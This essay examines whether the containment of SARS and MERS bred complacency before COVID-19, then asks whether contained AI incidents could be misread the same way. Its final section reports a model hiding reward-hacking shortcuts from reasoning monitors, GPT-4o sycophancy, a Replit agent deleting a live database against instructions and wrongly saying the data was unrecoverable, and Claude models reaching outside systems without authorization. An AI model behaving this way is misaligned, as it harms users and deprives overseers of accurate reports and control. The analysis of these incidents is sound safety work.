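Taiwan created a national command centre for epidemics in 2004. On 31 December 2019, the day WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan, Taiwanese officials began boarding flights from the city to check passengers for symptoms. In late January, Taiwan banned the export of masks and linked its health insurance and immigration records so doctors could see where a patient had travelled. Think Global Health credits Taiwan's modern tracing system to its experience of SARS, and describes how Taiwan increased mask production until it had enough to give some away.

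Hong Kong set up its Centre for Health Protection in 2004. In early 2020 it kept schools closed after the Lunar New Year holiday, and on 4 February it shut most of its border crossings with mainland China. Singapore introduced a colour-coded alert system after SARS and opened a 330-bed centre for infectious diseases in 2019. From 1 February 2020 it barred visitors who had recently been in mainland China.

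The United States introduced a similar travel ban only a day later, but the difference in testing was much bigger. The CDC's first test was faulty, which delayed mass testing while the virus spread. Britain gave up community testing in March, just as cases were rising quickly. According to BBC News, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore had used their experience of SARS and MERS to plan how to expand testing and tracing quickly, and that Britain had not learned from them.

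### The countries with the highest scores

In October 2019, just before the pandemic, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first for preparedness and Britain second. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, and Johns Hopkins University had used public information to rate 195 countries on 140 questions. CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps* reported that the United States scored 83.5 out of 100. The average was 40.2, and the main conclusion of NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) was that no country was fully prepared.

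The table compares these ranks with earlier deaths from SARS or MERS and with official COVID-19 death rates for 2020, which are rounded and miss some deaths.

| Place | Deaths from SARS or MERS | Rank in the 2019 index | COVID-19 deaths per million people by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 37 | Not ranked | Under 1 |
| Vietnam | 5 | 50 | Under 1 |
| Singapore | 33 | 24 | 5 |
| South Korea | 38 | 9 | 18 |
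| Hong Kong | 299 | Not ranked | 20 |
| Canada | 43 | 5 | 410 |
| New Zealand | 0 | 35 | 5 |
| Japan | 0 | 21 | 27 |
| United States | 0 | 1 | 1,050 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 2 | 1,100 |

On 26 February 2020, President Trump held up the ranking at a press briefing as evidence that the country was ready. NTI later corrected this reading in *Risky Business*, noting that a top score did not mean adequate preparation. The United States had ranked 175th for access to healthcare and scored zero for public confidence in government.

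Ten places are too few to judge the index, but larger studies also found it a poor guide. Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role*, reviewed 12 studies of COVID-19 mortality. Seven linked higher scores to more deaths, three linked them to fewer, and three found no significant link, with one study counted twice because its result reversed after 2021. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with death rates in major European Union countries and Britain. The correlation was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. The index could therefore look misleading, useless or fairly good depending only on the date chosen.

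Raw death counts are also biased against the index, because countries with high scores tend to have older populations and record deaths more completely. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, estimated infections and deaths in 177 countries, adjusted for age, income and other differences, and still found no meaningful association with preparedness scores. But *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, which corrected for incomplete data in a different way, found that a 10% higher score was associated with 13.5% fewer infections in the first 100 days after a country's first reported case.

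The most recent of these studies suggests that the index partly measures wealth. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared deaths in 59 countries with the number expected from earlier years. Countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened when the researchers analysed advanced and emerging economies separately. They used the 2021 edition of the index, so its scores may also reflect what countries did after the pandemic began.

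### How SARS shaped British planning

Britain had only four cases of SARS and no deaths, and the outbreak later shaped its official view of new diseases. Heather Hallett, the judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its *Module 1 report* (2024) that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

British risk assessments included one "reasonable worst-case scenario" for pandemic influenza and another for any other new infectious disease. In 2019, the influenza scenario involved 820,000 deaths. The other, which the health department had based solely on SARS, involved 200 deaths and 2,000 further casualties, with basic contact tracing bringing the outbreak under control. Planners therefore expected any new virus other than influenza to be about as easy to contain as SARS.

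Their expert advisers had been more careful. In 2013, a committee on dangerous pathogens called a new infectious disease "likely" but said it could not estimate the impact. The department nevertheless used a small number for the impact. Hallett called the lack of a larger scenario a fundamental error, because SARS and MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable.

From 2008 to 2019, the risk assessments also repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. When the Inquiry asked for it, the government could not produce one. Hallett received only interim plans that two health agencies had written for SARS in 2003 and for MERS in 2014. She was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

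This is some of the strongest evidence that a contained outbreak led officials to underestimate the next one, because it comes from documents written before the pandemic. It does not show that officials felt proud or safe after SARS. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning office, told the Inquiry that the office did not have the capacity to prepare for many scenarios. An office that can prepare for only one small scenario might choose SARS only because the data are available.

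Hallett's second report, published in November 2025, covered decisions during the pandemic and summed up the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late". It cited modelling suggesting that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. Poor planning explains only part of that delay, since ministers could have acted sooner even with a bad plan.

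### A "false sense of security" in the United States

Many American experts also expected the new virus to behave like earlier ones. *Many US Health Experts Underestimated the Coronavirus … Until It Was Too Late*, a KFF Health News investigation from December 2020, quotes several of them. On 24 January, William Schaffner of Vanderbilt University called the risk to Americans "trivial" compared with influenza. As late as 2 March, the vaccine researcher Paul Offit said he could not imagine the virus doing a tenth of the damage that influenza does each year.

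Amesh Adalja of Johns Hopkins University said that 20 years of good luck with SARS, MERS, Ebola, Zika, bird flu and the mild 2009 pandemic had given Americans a "false sense of security". Lawrence Gostin of Georgetown University admitted that he had underestimated COVID-19 at first, but he compared the earlier outbreaks to fire alarms with no fire, which is closer to a cry-wolf effect than to near-miss complacency.

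Anthony Fauci, then the government's leading expert on infectious diseases, was more forgiving. He thought it had been reasonable in January to expect something like SARS or MERS, given how little anyone knew. This is a fair defence of the first guess, but it is less convincing for later weeks, when reports were accumulating of people spreading the virus before they had symptoms. Many scientists doubted the reports because SARS and MERS patients had not been contagious that early. Health officials told healthy people not to buy masks, partly to save them for hospitals, and the CDC did not change its advice until April.

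Adalja had led a 2018 project on which kinds of virus could cause a pandemic, and he began writing about the new virus on 20 January 2020, convinced that nobody could contain it, so he was not speaking only from hindsight. He had lived through the same 20 years of luck as his colleagues, but unlike them he had studied the traits of dangerous viruses instead of relying on how recent outbreaks had ended.

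### A statistical test of the effect of SARS

Ru, Yang and Zou (2020), in *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic*, tested whether experience of SARS made a difference, starting with Google searches in 178 countries and territories from 20 to 31 January 2020, when most had no confirmed cases. People in the ten places outside mainland China with SARS deaths searched for "SARS" and "coronavirus" much more than people elsewhere. The gap remained after they adjusted for income, population, continent, trade with China and local COVID-19 cases.

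The researchers then followed 142 governments from their first confirmed case until they introduced measures such as closing schools. Governments everywhere were more likely to act as cases rose, but those in places with SARS deaths reacted more strongly. The estimates imply that each doubling of cases multiplied the chance of closing all schools on a given day by about 2.5 in places with SARS deaths and 1.5 elsewhere. For closing workplaces, the figures were about 2.5 and 1.3. In the version published in 2021, Ru and colleagues also found that people in countries with SARS experience complied better with social distancing rules.

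These results fit the theory, but they rest on very few places. The main comparison groups France, which had one SARS death, with Hong Kong, which had 299. South Korea counts as a country without outbreak experience because it had no SARS deaths and the study leaves out MERS. The researchers found the same pattern outside Asia, but the only countries there with SARS deaths were Canada (43), France (one) and South Africa (one). They also compared COVID-19 cases and deaths, but only up to May 2020 and without adjusting for other differences between countries.

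### Other explanations for East Asia's success

Taiwan, Singapore and South Korea had advantages besides their experience of earlier outbreaks. Taiwan and Singapore are islands, and South Korea's only land border is closed, so all three could easily check new arrivals. Taiwan also had political reasons to distrust reassurances from Beijing. But Britain is also an island and did badly, so geography helps only if the government uses it to control arrivals.

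Trust may matter more than experience of past outbreaks. Bollyky and colleagues found fewer infections in countries where people trusted each other and their government more, and where corruption was lower. If the link is causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 40% of infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13%. Even so, most of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained. The study could not compare trust with experience of outbreaks, because it estimated past exposure to related viruses from the number of bat species that carry them.

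The effects of experience and trust are also hard to separate. In early March 2020, 78% of South Koreans surveyed agreed that the government should ease human rights protections to fight the virus. They may have accepted intrusive tracing because they generally trusted the authorities or because they remembered MERS. Their acceptance had limits, and by the end of that month the government was publishing less about each patient's movements.

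Japan and New Zealand show that a country could do well without an earlier painful outbreak. Japan had no recorded cases of SARS or MERS, although an expert quoted by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine included it among the countries that had learned from "battling" them. New Zealand had one probable case of SARS. Like Britain, it had planned mainly for influenza, but in March 2020 its government dropped that approach, closed the border and set out to eliminate the virus. According to *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered*, New Zealand had fewer deaths than expected in a normal year. It had the advantage of time, because the virus arrived late and its leaders could see what was happening in Italy.

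### Why Toronto did worse

Toronto is the hardest case for the theory. SARS killed more people there than anywhere else outside Asia and came back after hospitals relaxed their precautions, so the lessons should have been unusually clear. Canada responded by creating a national public health agency in 2004. But by the end of 2020, Canada's COVID-19 death rate was about 20 times Hong Kong's, though less than half that of the United States.

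*The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy* describes how Canada's preparations decayed. Spending on warehouses for the national emergency stockpile fell from $7.7 million in 2010–11 to $2.5 million in 2019, when officials threw away two million expired masks. The Canadian program that had detected early signs of SARS was told in late 2018 to concentrate on domestic issues. The study draws on a theory that vigilance starts to fade within a year or two of a disaster and is largely gone after ten. That fits Canada, and it is consistent with South Korea, where COVID-19 came only five years after MERS. It does not fit Taiwan, Hong Kong or Singapore, which stayed vigilant even though, as in Toronto, 17 years had passed since SARS.

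One possible reason for the difference is that SARS in Canada was mostly confined to one city, while the federal government ran the stockpile and the warning system. In Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, the government that had handled the outbreak also controlled the budget to prepare for the next one.

Toronto's hospitals still applied the lessons of SARS. According to Think Global Health, the hospital that treated Canada's first COVID-19 patient had isolation rooms, trained staff and a record of everyone who entered. Hospitals across the country cleared beds for a surge of patients, but most never needed them. Nursing homes were hit hardest, accounting for about four in five of Canada's COVID-19 deaths by July 2020. The army sent more than 1,600 people to help. Laboratories were still faxing test results to local health offices, and Ontario's tracking software, developed in 2004 after SARS,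 could not keep up.

Ashleigh Tuite, an epidemiologist at the University of Toronto, thought SARS had helped the city prepare but had also led people to expect another disease like it. Singapore's preparations had a similar weakness. Its contact tracers did well at first, but in April 2020 the virus spread through crowded dormitories for migrant workers, who eventually accounted for more than 50,000 cases. Few of them died, largely because they were young. If the virus had spread as widely in nursing homes, Singapore's death rate might have been closer to Canada's.

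Painful experience can make a place prepare more, but for the wrong disease. Toronto had prepared to isolate visibly ill people, which had been enough to stop SARS. South Korea had also improved its hospitals, but its ability to test thousands of people a day was more useful against COVID-19, which spread before symptoms appeared. It had developed that ability after an outbreak of MERS, which hardly spreads without symptoms, so it was partly luck that its preparations suited COVID-19.

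## Was complacency the cause, or do other explanations fit better?

A government may prepare badly because it feels safe, or because it knows the danger but spends its money on something else. Either could explain Canada's expired masks and Britain's missing SARS plan. Blaming complacency therefore requires evidence that it fits the record better than other explanations, of which there are at least four.

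| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Near-miss complacency | Officials cite earlier containment as a reason for confidence, and preparations weaken more after a lucky escape than after a disaster |
| Political incentives | Governments spend little on prevention even when they know the danger, and a lot once people are suffering |
| Panic and neglect | Attention and money decline within a few years of any outbreak, contained or not |
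| Planning for the wrong threat | Preparations stay serious but suit a different disease, usually influenza |
| Hindsight | Records from before 2020 contain warnings about many dangers, and little marks out the one that came true |

### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in each county. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, about 0.77 percentage points for an increase from $1 to $10 per person. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning, had no measurable effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

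They estimated that 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. That 1% cost about $6.7 million and prevented about $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 for every dollar. Flood walls and similar projects last for many years, so the total saving was about $15 per dollar after allowing for interest and wear. The next dollar would probably save less than this average, because governments tend to do the most urgent projects first. The estimate is also for floods and storms, so it may be a poor guide to pandemics.

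The voting results do not show that people dislike prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, and 69% wanted to put prevention before relief, while 20% wanted the opposite. The researchers also described imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Voters also approved nine of the 11 disaster prevention referendums that state legislatures put on the ballot between 1990 and 2022.

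Both studies could be right if voters rarely hear about prevention. Gilens and colleagues told people what each governor had done, whereas real voters see relief workers on the news and may never learn about a new flood wall. Politicians may also misjudge the public. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think people care more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. A politician who believes this has little reason to spend on prevention, however dangerous the next virus might be.

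Peter Sands, who chaired an international group on paying for preparedness, wrote on a World Bank blog that it is always easier to find money to respond to an outbreak than to prevent one. His claim fits the American response to Ebola, in which Congress approved billions of dollars after the virus had reached Dallas. But it does not explain why Congress later raised the CDC's regular budget for global health security in years without a major outbreak at home, or why elected governments in Taiwan and South Korea prepared so thoroughly.

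### Panic and neglect

In September 2019, a few months before COVID-19 appeared, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which WHO and the World Bank had set up the year before, complained of "a cycle of panic and neglect" in *A World at Risk* (2019). It said governments increased their efforts during a serious threat and quickly forgot about them afterwards. Sands had used similar words in the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness' *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017), writing that "we become complacent" as memories of the last outbreak fade.

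Sands was describing forgetting, which differs from near-miss complacency because a minister who has forgotten SARS has no opinion about what stopped it. If forgetting is the main cause, attention should also fade after outbreaks that nobody contained.

Research on these diseases has followed that pattern. *How scientific research reacts to international public health emergencies* counted papers on SARS, H1N1 influenza, Ebola and Zika. For each disease, the number peaked within two years of the outbreak and then declined, even for H1N1, which had caused a pandemic. Papers on SARS peaked at 716 in 2004 and fell steadily for the next 15 years. *Scientometric trends for coronaviruses and other emerging viral infections* found that research on SARS and MERS did not grow relative to research on other diseases, even though WHO named them as research priorities in 2017 and 2018.

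Even a catastrophe may not hold people's attention for long. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters ranked flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed, and some repairs had been finished by then, but the drop is large. Healy and Malhotra, who cite these surveys, also point to Hurricane Betsy, which struck the city in 1965. It led to a federal project to improve the levees, which was due to be finished by 1978 but was still incomplete when Katrina arrived in 2005.

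*Research and Development of Medical Countermeasures for Emerging Infectious Diseases, China, 1990–2022* found that China's work on new diseases lost momentum after 2017 and was back at its 2011 level by 2019. Forgetting explains this decline better than near-miss complacency does, because China had more SARS deaths than any other country and the painful memory should have protected its research.

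Forgetting takes time, though, and New Orleans also had a near miss too recent to forget. Harford (2020), in *Why we fail to prepare for disasters*, describes how Hurricane Ivan headed for the city in September 2004 and then turned aside. The roads had jammed, and more than 100,000 people had no car to leave in. Emergency officials were "under no illusions" about the danger, according to a book that Harford quotes, but the city was still unprepared when Katrina struck eleven months later. Those officials had neither forgotten nor dismissed the risk, although eleven months would not have been enough time to rebuild the levees.

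### Planning for influenza

Britain's Exercise Cygnus in October 2016 and the American exercise Crimson Contagion in 2019 both simulated an influenza pandemic. In the American scenario, tourists brought a new virus home from China and it infected 110 million people. Planners who prepare for an influenza pandemic are taking a severe threat seriously, and some of what they need, such as protective equipment, is also useful against a coronavirus.

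In Britain, however, near-miss complacency was connected to planning for influenza. The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* quotes Hallett's finding that using SARS as the model for other new diseases "sent the message" that these diseases would not spread well enough to cause a pandemic. The containment of SARS thus gave planners a reason to concentrate on influenza.

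Other planners did consider the right kind of virus. Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump* describes Clade X, an exercise that Johns Hopkins University held in Washington in May 2018. The exercise's engineered respiratory virus caused few or no symptoms in half of the people it infected. It spread unnoticed, and travel bans failed to stop it. In Event 201, held in New York in October 2019, a fictional coronavirus began in Brazil and killed 65 million people within 18 months.

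### Warnings in hindsight

Event 201 was one of dozens of simulations and evaluations over two decades, though it looks prophetic now. Two early exercises, Dark Winter in 2001 and Atlantic Storm in 2005, simulated smallpox attacks. If terrorists had released smallpox in 2020, people would probably now cite those exercises as the warnings governments ignored.

The Monitoring Board's warning was also less specific than it seems. It described a "very real threat" of a respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people, but that number was based on a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic in today's larger population. WHO had tracked 1,483 epidemic events between 2011 and 2018, and nobody could predict which kind of virus would cause the next pandemic, or when.

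Governments could prepare without knowing that, because masks, trained staff and the capacity to test many people help against most respiratory viruses. The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans* reports that scientists had considered a coronavirus pandemic a "reasonable bet" before 2020. The business professor Michael Watkins had also anticipated a shortage of masks in his notes for a pandemic exercise at Harvard, which he sent to Harford. The notes were dated 12 October 2002, five weeks before the first known SARS patient fell ill.

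### Who was complacent?

Many specialists were clearly not complacent. Gro Harlem Brundtland said in 2003 that the defences against SARS had held "just barely", and she was co-chair of the Monitoring Board when it wrote in 2019 that the world was not prepared. By July 2019, 103 countries had run simulation exercises and 59 had written national plans for health emergencies. Governments that thought their defences were good enough would have had little reason to do this, though some may have done it mainly to satisfy WHO or foreign donors.

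The people who control budgets may have felt differently. Ryan Morhard of the World Economic Forum helped stage Event 201 because he worried that world leaders were not taking pandemics seriously enough. Tom Inglesby, whose centre at Johns Hopkins ran Clade X, thought the small number of American deaths from MERS and Ebola might have given policymakers a false sense of security. Inglesby had worked with policymakers for years, but this is still only his impression of what they believed.

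Exercises sometimes led to action. Inglesby said that the exercises Dark Winter and Atlantic Storm, along with fresh memories of the 2001 terrorist and anthrax attacks, encouraged Congress to pass a law to improve preparedness in 2006. Later exercises brought in much less money. After Crimson Contagion, officials reported that the US health department had neither clear authority to lead a pandemic response nor access to the funds for one. That report is hard to reconcile with complacency inside the department, but COVID-19 arrived only months later, leaving little time to act on it.

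British officials seem to have been more confident. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* quotes Hallett's finding that many people in Britain and abroad believed the country was among the best prepared in the world. This overconfidence did not necessarily come from a near miss. Britain had hardly any SARS cases to contain, so its influenza plans may have been a more important source of confidence.

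### What research gained and lost

The outbreaks also produced lasting scientific gains. In January 2017, after the West African Ebola epidemic, a group including Norway, India, the Gates Foundation and the British charity Wellcome launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) to develop vaccines against epidemic diseases.

Through research on MERS, scientists learned how to hold the spike, the protein that a coronavirus uses to enter cells, in the shape it has before entry by changing two of its building blocks. This makes the spike a better target for antibodies. Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech used this change in the COVID-19 vaccines that regulators first authorized in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. But before the pandemic, progress towards finished vaccines and treatments had been slow. According to *Antibodies and vaccines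 against Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus*, a review from June 2019, only two MERS vaccines had entered early safety trials, and SARS still had no approved vaccine or treatment.

One reason was limited research funding. In Undark's *For Experts Who Study Coronaviruses, a Grim Vindication* (2020), Linda Saif, a virologist at Ohio State University, said that within a few years of SARS, health funding agencies "no longer regarded coronaviruses as a high public health threat" compared with other diseases. She found it very hard to get funding to continue studying how steroids affected pigs infected with a coronavirus. Researchers in large consortia were less affected.

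Saif's account is some of the best evidence that funders felt safe, but it suggests they felt safe because they thought the virus was gone, not because they thought health workers could stop the next one. There have been no known SARS infections since 2004, so it was defensible to move money to diseases that were still killing people.

Bruno Canard, a French virologist, gave Medical Xpress (2020) another reason for the decline in SARS research. He said that European Union countries had launched coordinated research programs after SARS, but that the programs lost funding because of the 2008 financial crisis. The crisis may have made the decline worse, but it cannot have started it, because the number of SARS papers was already falling in 2005.

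Drug companies had commercial reasons to stop working on SARS. Fortune (2020) reported that Sanofi and others were reviving SARS work that had been shelved or given low priority years earlier. Once SARS had disappeared, companies had no patients to test a treatment on and nobody to sell it to, whatever they believed about the next outbreak.

### "We thought we were safe" or "we knew and did not pay"

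The best evidence for distinguishing these two explanations would be documents from before 2020 in which officials gave their reasons. A budget memo that cited the containment of SARS to justify a cut would support complacency, as would a risk assessment that assumed the next virus would behave like the last one. If officials knew the danger and did not pay, the records might instead show a severe forecast and a costed plan that they refused to fund. Public speeches are less useful, because ministers have reasons to sound calm whatever they believe.

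The evidence from Britain supports more than one explanation. Its SARS-based scenario of about 200 deaths points to complacency. But Ian Boyd, a scientific adviser to the government at the time of Exercise Cygnus, wrote in March 2020 that "we learnt what would help" but did not necessarily do it. He said many parts of government thought the necessary policies were medicine so strong that it "would be spat out". Boyd was writing after the pandemic had begun, so minutes of government discussions from the time would be better evidence.

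In California, the main problem seems to have been money. In 2006, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger announced a stockpile that was to include 50 million respirator masks and 2,400 portable ventilators. His successor, Jerry Brown, cut its funding after a recession. By July 2019, 51 countries had calculated what their national plans would cost, but the Monitoring Board found that low- and middle-income countries were also struggling to pay for the basic capacities that international rules required.

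There is good evidence that interest in coronaviruses declined after SARS, and that British planners expected most new diseases to be as easy to contain. For most other governments, it is only an inference that the memory of containment made officials feel safe and so prepare less. Officials who closed offices or cut budgets usually gave other reasons, such as efficiency or a shortage of money. Political incentives and forgetting therefore better explain why governments spent so little. Near-miss complacency is more useful for explaining what some governments expected a new coronavirus to do. More money alone would not have corrected that expectation, because a fully funded British plan based on SARS would still have been designed for a small outbreak.

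## Could contained AI incidents be misread in the same way?

British planners used SARS as their model for new diseases because it was the example they had. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have a growing record of incidents that ended without catastrophe. If they use that record to judge stronger AI models, they could make a similar mistake.

### What the mistake would be

An AI incident may end harmlessly because a safeguard stopped it, such as training, monitoring, access limits or human review. It may also end harmlessly because the model was too weak to do serious damage, its conduct was easy to see, or the damage was easy to undo. The outcome is a reason to trust the safeguards on a stronger model only if a safeguard stopped the incident and did not depend on the weaker model's limitations.

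Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, tries to change a company's payment records without permission. If access controls block the change, the company has some evidence that those controls work. If the agent fails because it misunderstands the accounting software, the attempt hasn't tested the controls, and a more capable agent might succeed. A manager who records both incidents as "attempted change, no loss" won't be able to tell from the records which one tested the controls.

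| Why little harm followed | Closest counterpart in the outbreaks | Would it protect against a stronger model? |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard stopped the incident | Hospitals isolated SARS patients | Probably, if the safeguard works whatever the model's abilities |
| The model was too weak | MERS spreads poorly outside hospitals | No |
| The model's conduct was easy to see | SARS patients had symptoms before they were very infectious | Only if the stronger model's conduct is as visible |
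| People could undo the damage | Ebola spread slowly enough for a late response to catch up | Only if its damage is also reversible |

In a deliberate laboratory test, researchers may put a model in an invented situation that gives it a reason to deceive or disobey, to see how it behaves. A bad result is not a near miss, because nobody outside the laboratory is in danger. The test can show what a model is capable of, but it provides little evidence about whether a company would notice and stop the same conduct during ordinary use.

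### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, regularly assesses the dangers of its own systems, including misalignment, in which a model behaves in harmful ways that its developers did not intend. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. In February it had rated the risk as very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

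METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to make its models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

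If the risk is low because AI systems have limited capabilities, that is little evidence of how well Anthropic's safeguards work, just as the absence of a MERS pandemic is little evidence of how well health agencies performed. This protection is also temporary, because developers are working to make the systems more capable.

In its own argument, Anthropic considered its models unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and it expected its safeguards to prevent catastrophic harm from most kinds of misalignment. It thought they were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had undetected misalignment that affected its behaviour everywhere.

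Anthropic also argued that experience with its earlier models made severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. This part of its argument most resembles using SARS to predict the next coronavirus. The inference is better than the British planners' because Anthropic built both generations of models and knows how their training differed. But it still assumes that the new models resemble the old ones in the relevant ways. Anthropic listed several reasons they might not, including that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

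METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considered whether two older models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, could contribute to a later catastrophe by acting on their own. METR agreed with Anthropic that this risk was "very low but not negligible", partly because the models' capabilities were limited. By August 2026, Anthropic had gone longer without a catastrophe, but its estimate of the risk was higher. Anyone who judged the company's safety only by its record would have become more confident over the same period.

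Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described the review as relatively lightweight. They could therefore judge how well Anthropic had argued its case, but they did not test the safeguards. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions.

A METR team with much more access reviewed another part of the report, on the danger of AI systems speeding up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the team agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If so, their safety margin had shrunk before the company recognized it.

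The risk report also disclosed a gap in the automatic filters that Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reported that the filters had not covered 133 million conversations with contractors over eleven months. Even if none of those contractors misused the models, that would be evidence about the contractors rather than the filters, which were off during those conversations.

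### Google's training penalty

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. This works only while a model's reasoning reflects what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how training can weaken that connection. Google meant to penalize a model for taking shortcuts, or scoring well without doing the task properly, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too.

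The number of openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who looked only at the first number would have thought the penalty was a great success.

The fall in open shortcuts could explain some of that rise. If open shortcuts fell by 61% and the number of unmentioned ones stayed the same, the unmentioned share would rise to about 24%, just as the share of silent infections rises when isolation improves. But 36.4% is well above 24%, so if both of Google's figures describe the same tasks, the model was probably also taking more shortcuts without mentioning them. The total number of shortcuts may still have fallen, but we can't work out by how much from the drop in open discussion.

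Suppose a monitor used as a safeguard catches 90% of the shortcuts that a model mentions and none of the others. It catches 80% of all shortcuts when 11.2% go unmentioned, but only 57% when 36.4% do, even though the monitor itself is no worse.

Google discovered the problem in its own training process and cited this result as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning. It must have had another way of detecting shortcuts to count the ones that went unmentioned. A company that relied only on written reasoning would have seen just the 61% improvement.

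Other developers have made related mistakes. Anthropic disclosed that it had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had done so "quite a lot". This makes clean-looking reasoning weaker evidence of good behaviour, though it does not prove that Claude's reasoning became misleading.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

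On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users shared absurd examples online, and on 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI explained in early May that its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. A few expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and decided to go ahead, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to add such a test and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even without quantitative evidence.

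The safeguards before release failed, and the incident ended quickly because the flattery was obvious and OpenAI could bring back the old model. A subtler change might have lasted for months. Emmett Shear, who briefly led OpenAI in 2023, argued that the problem was wider than one bad update because developers train models to please people at the expense of honesty. He called the result dangerous.

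It is also uncertain how much of the harm was reversible. In November 2025, seven lawsuits in California accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, and blamed it for suicides and delusions. The allegations concern the model in general more than the three days in April. But if they are right, removing the worst version left a milder form of the problem in place and made it easier to think the problem was over.

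### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then produced a message that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it with Replit's ordinary restore function.

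Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began separating live databases from development databases and worked on a mode that would let customers plan changes without the agent carrying them out. Lemkin complained that users had no way to enforce a freeze on changes.

The restore function was a safeguard, so the outcome wasn't due to luck alone. But it protects only against reversible damage and would not have helped if the agent had published the records instead. Separating the databases should protect customers from a more capable agent too, because it doesn't rely on the agent following instructions. The separation therefore gave Replit better grounds for confidence than the recovery did.

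### Claude's access to real systems in 2026

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems. All four happened during security tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected the models to the open internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic builds into its public versions.

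These began as laboratory tests but count as real incidents because they affected outsiders who had not agreed to take part. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while collecting material to share with METR, the company found transcripts that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged. The review found nothing else as serious.

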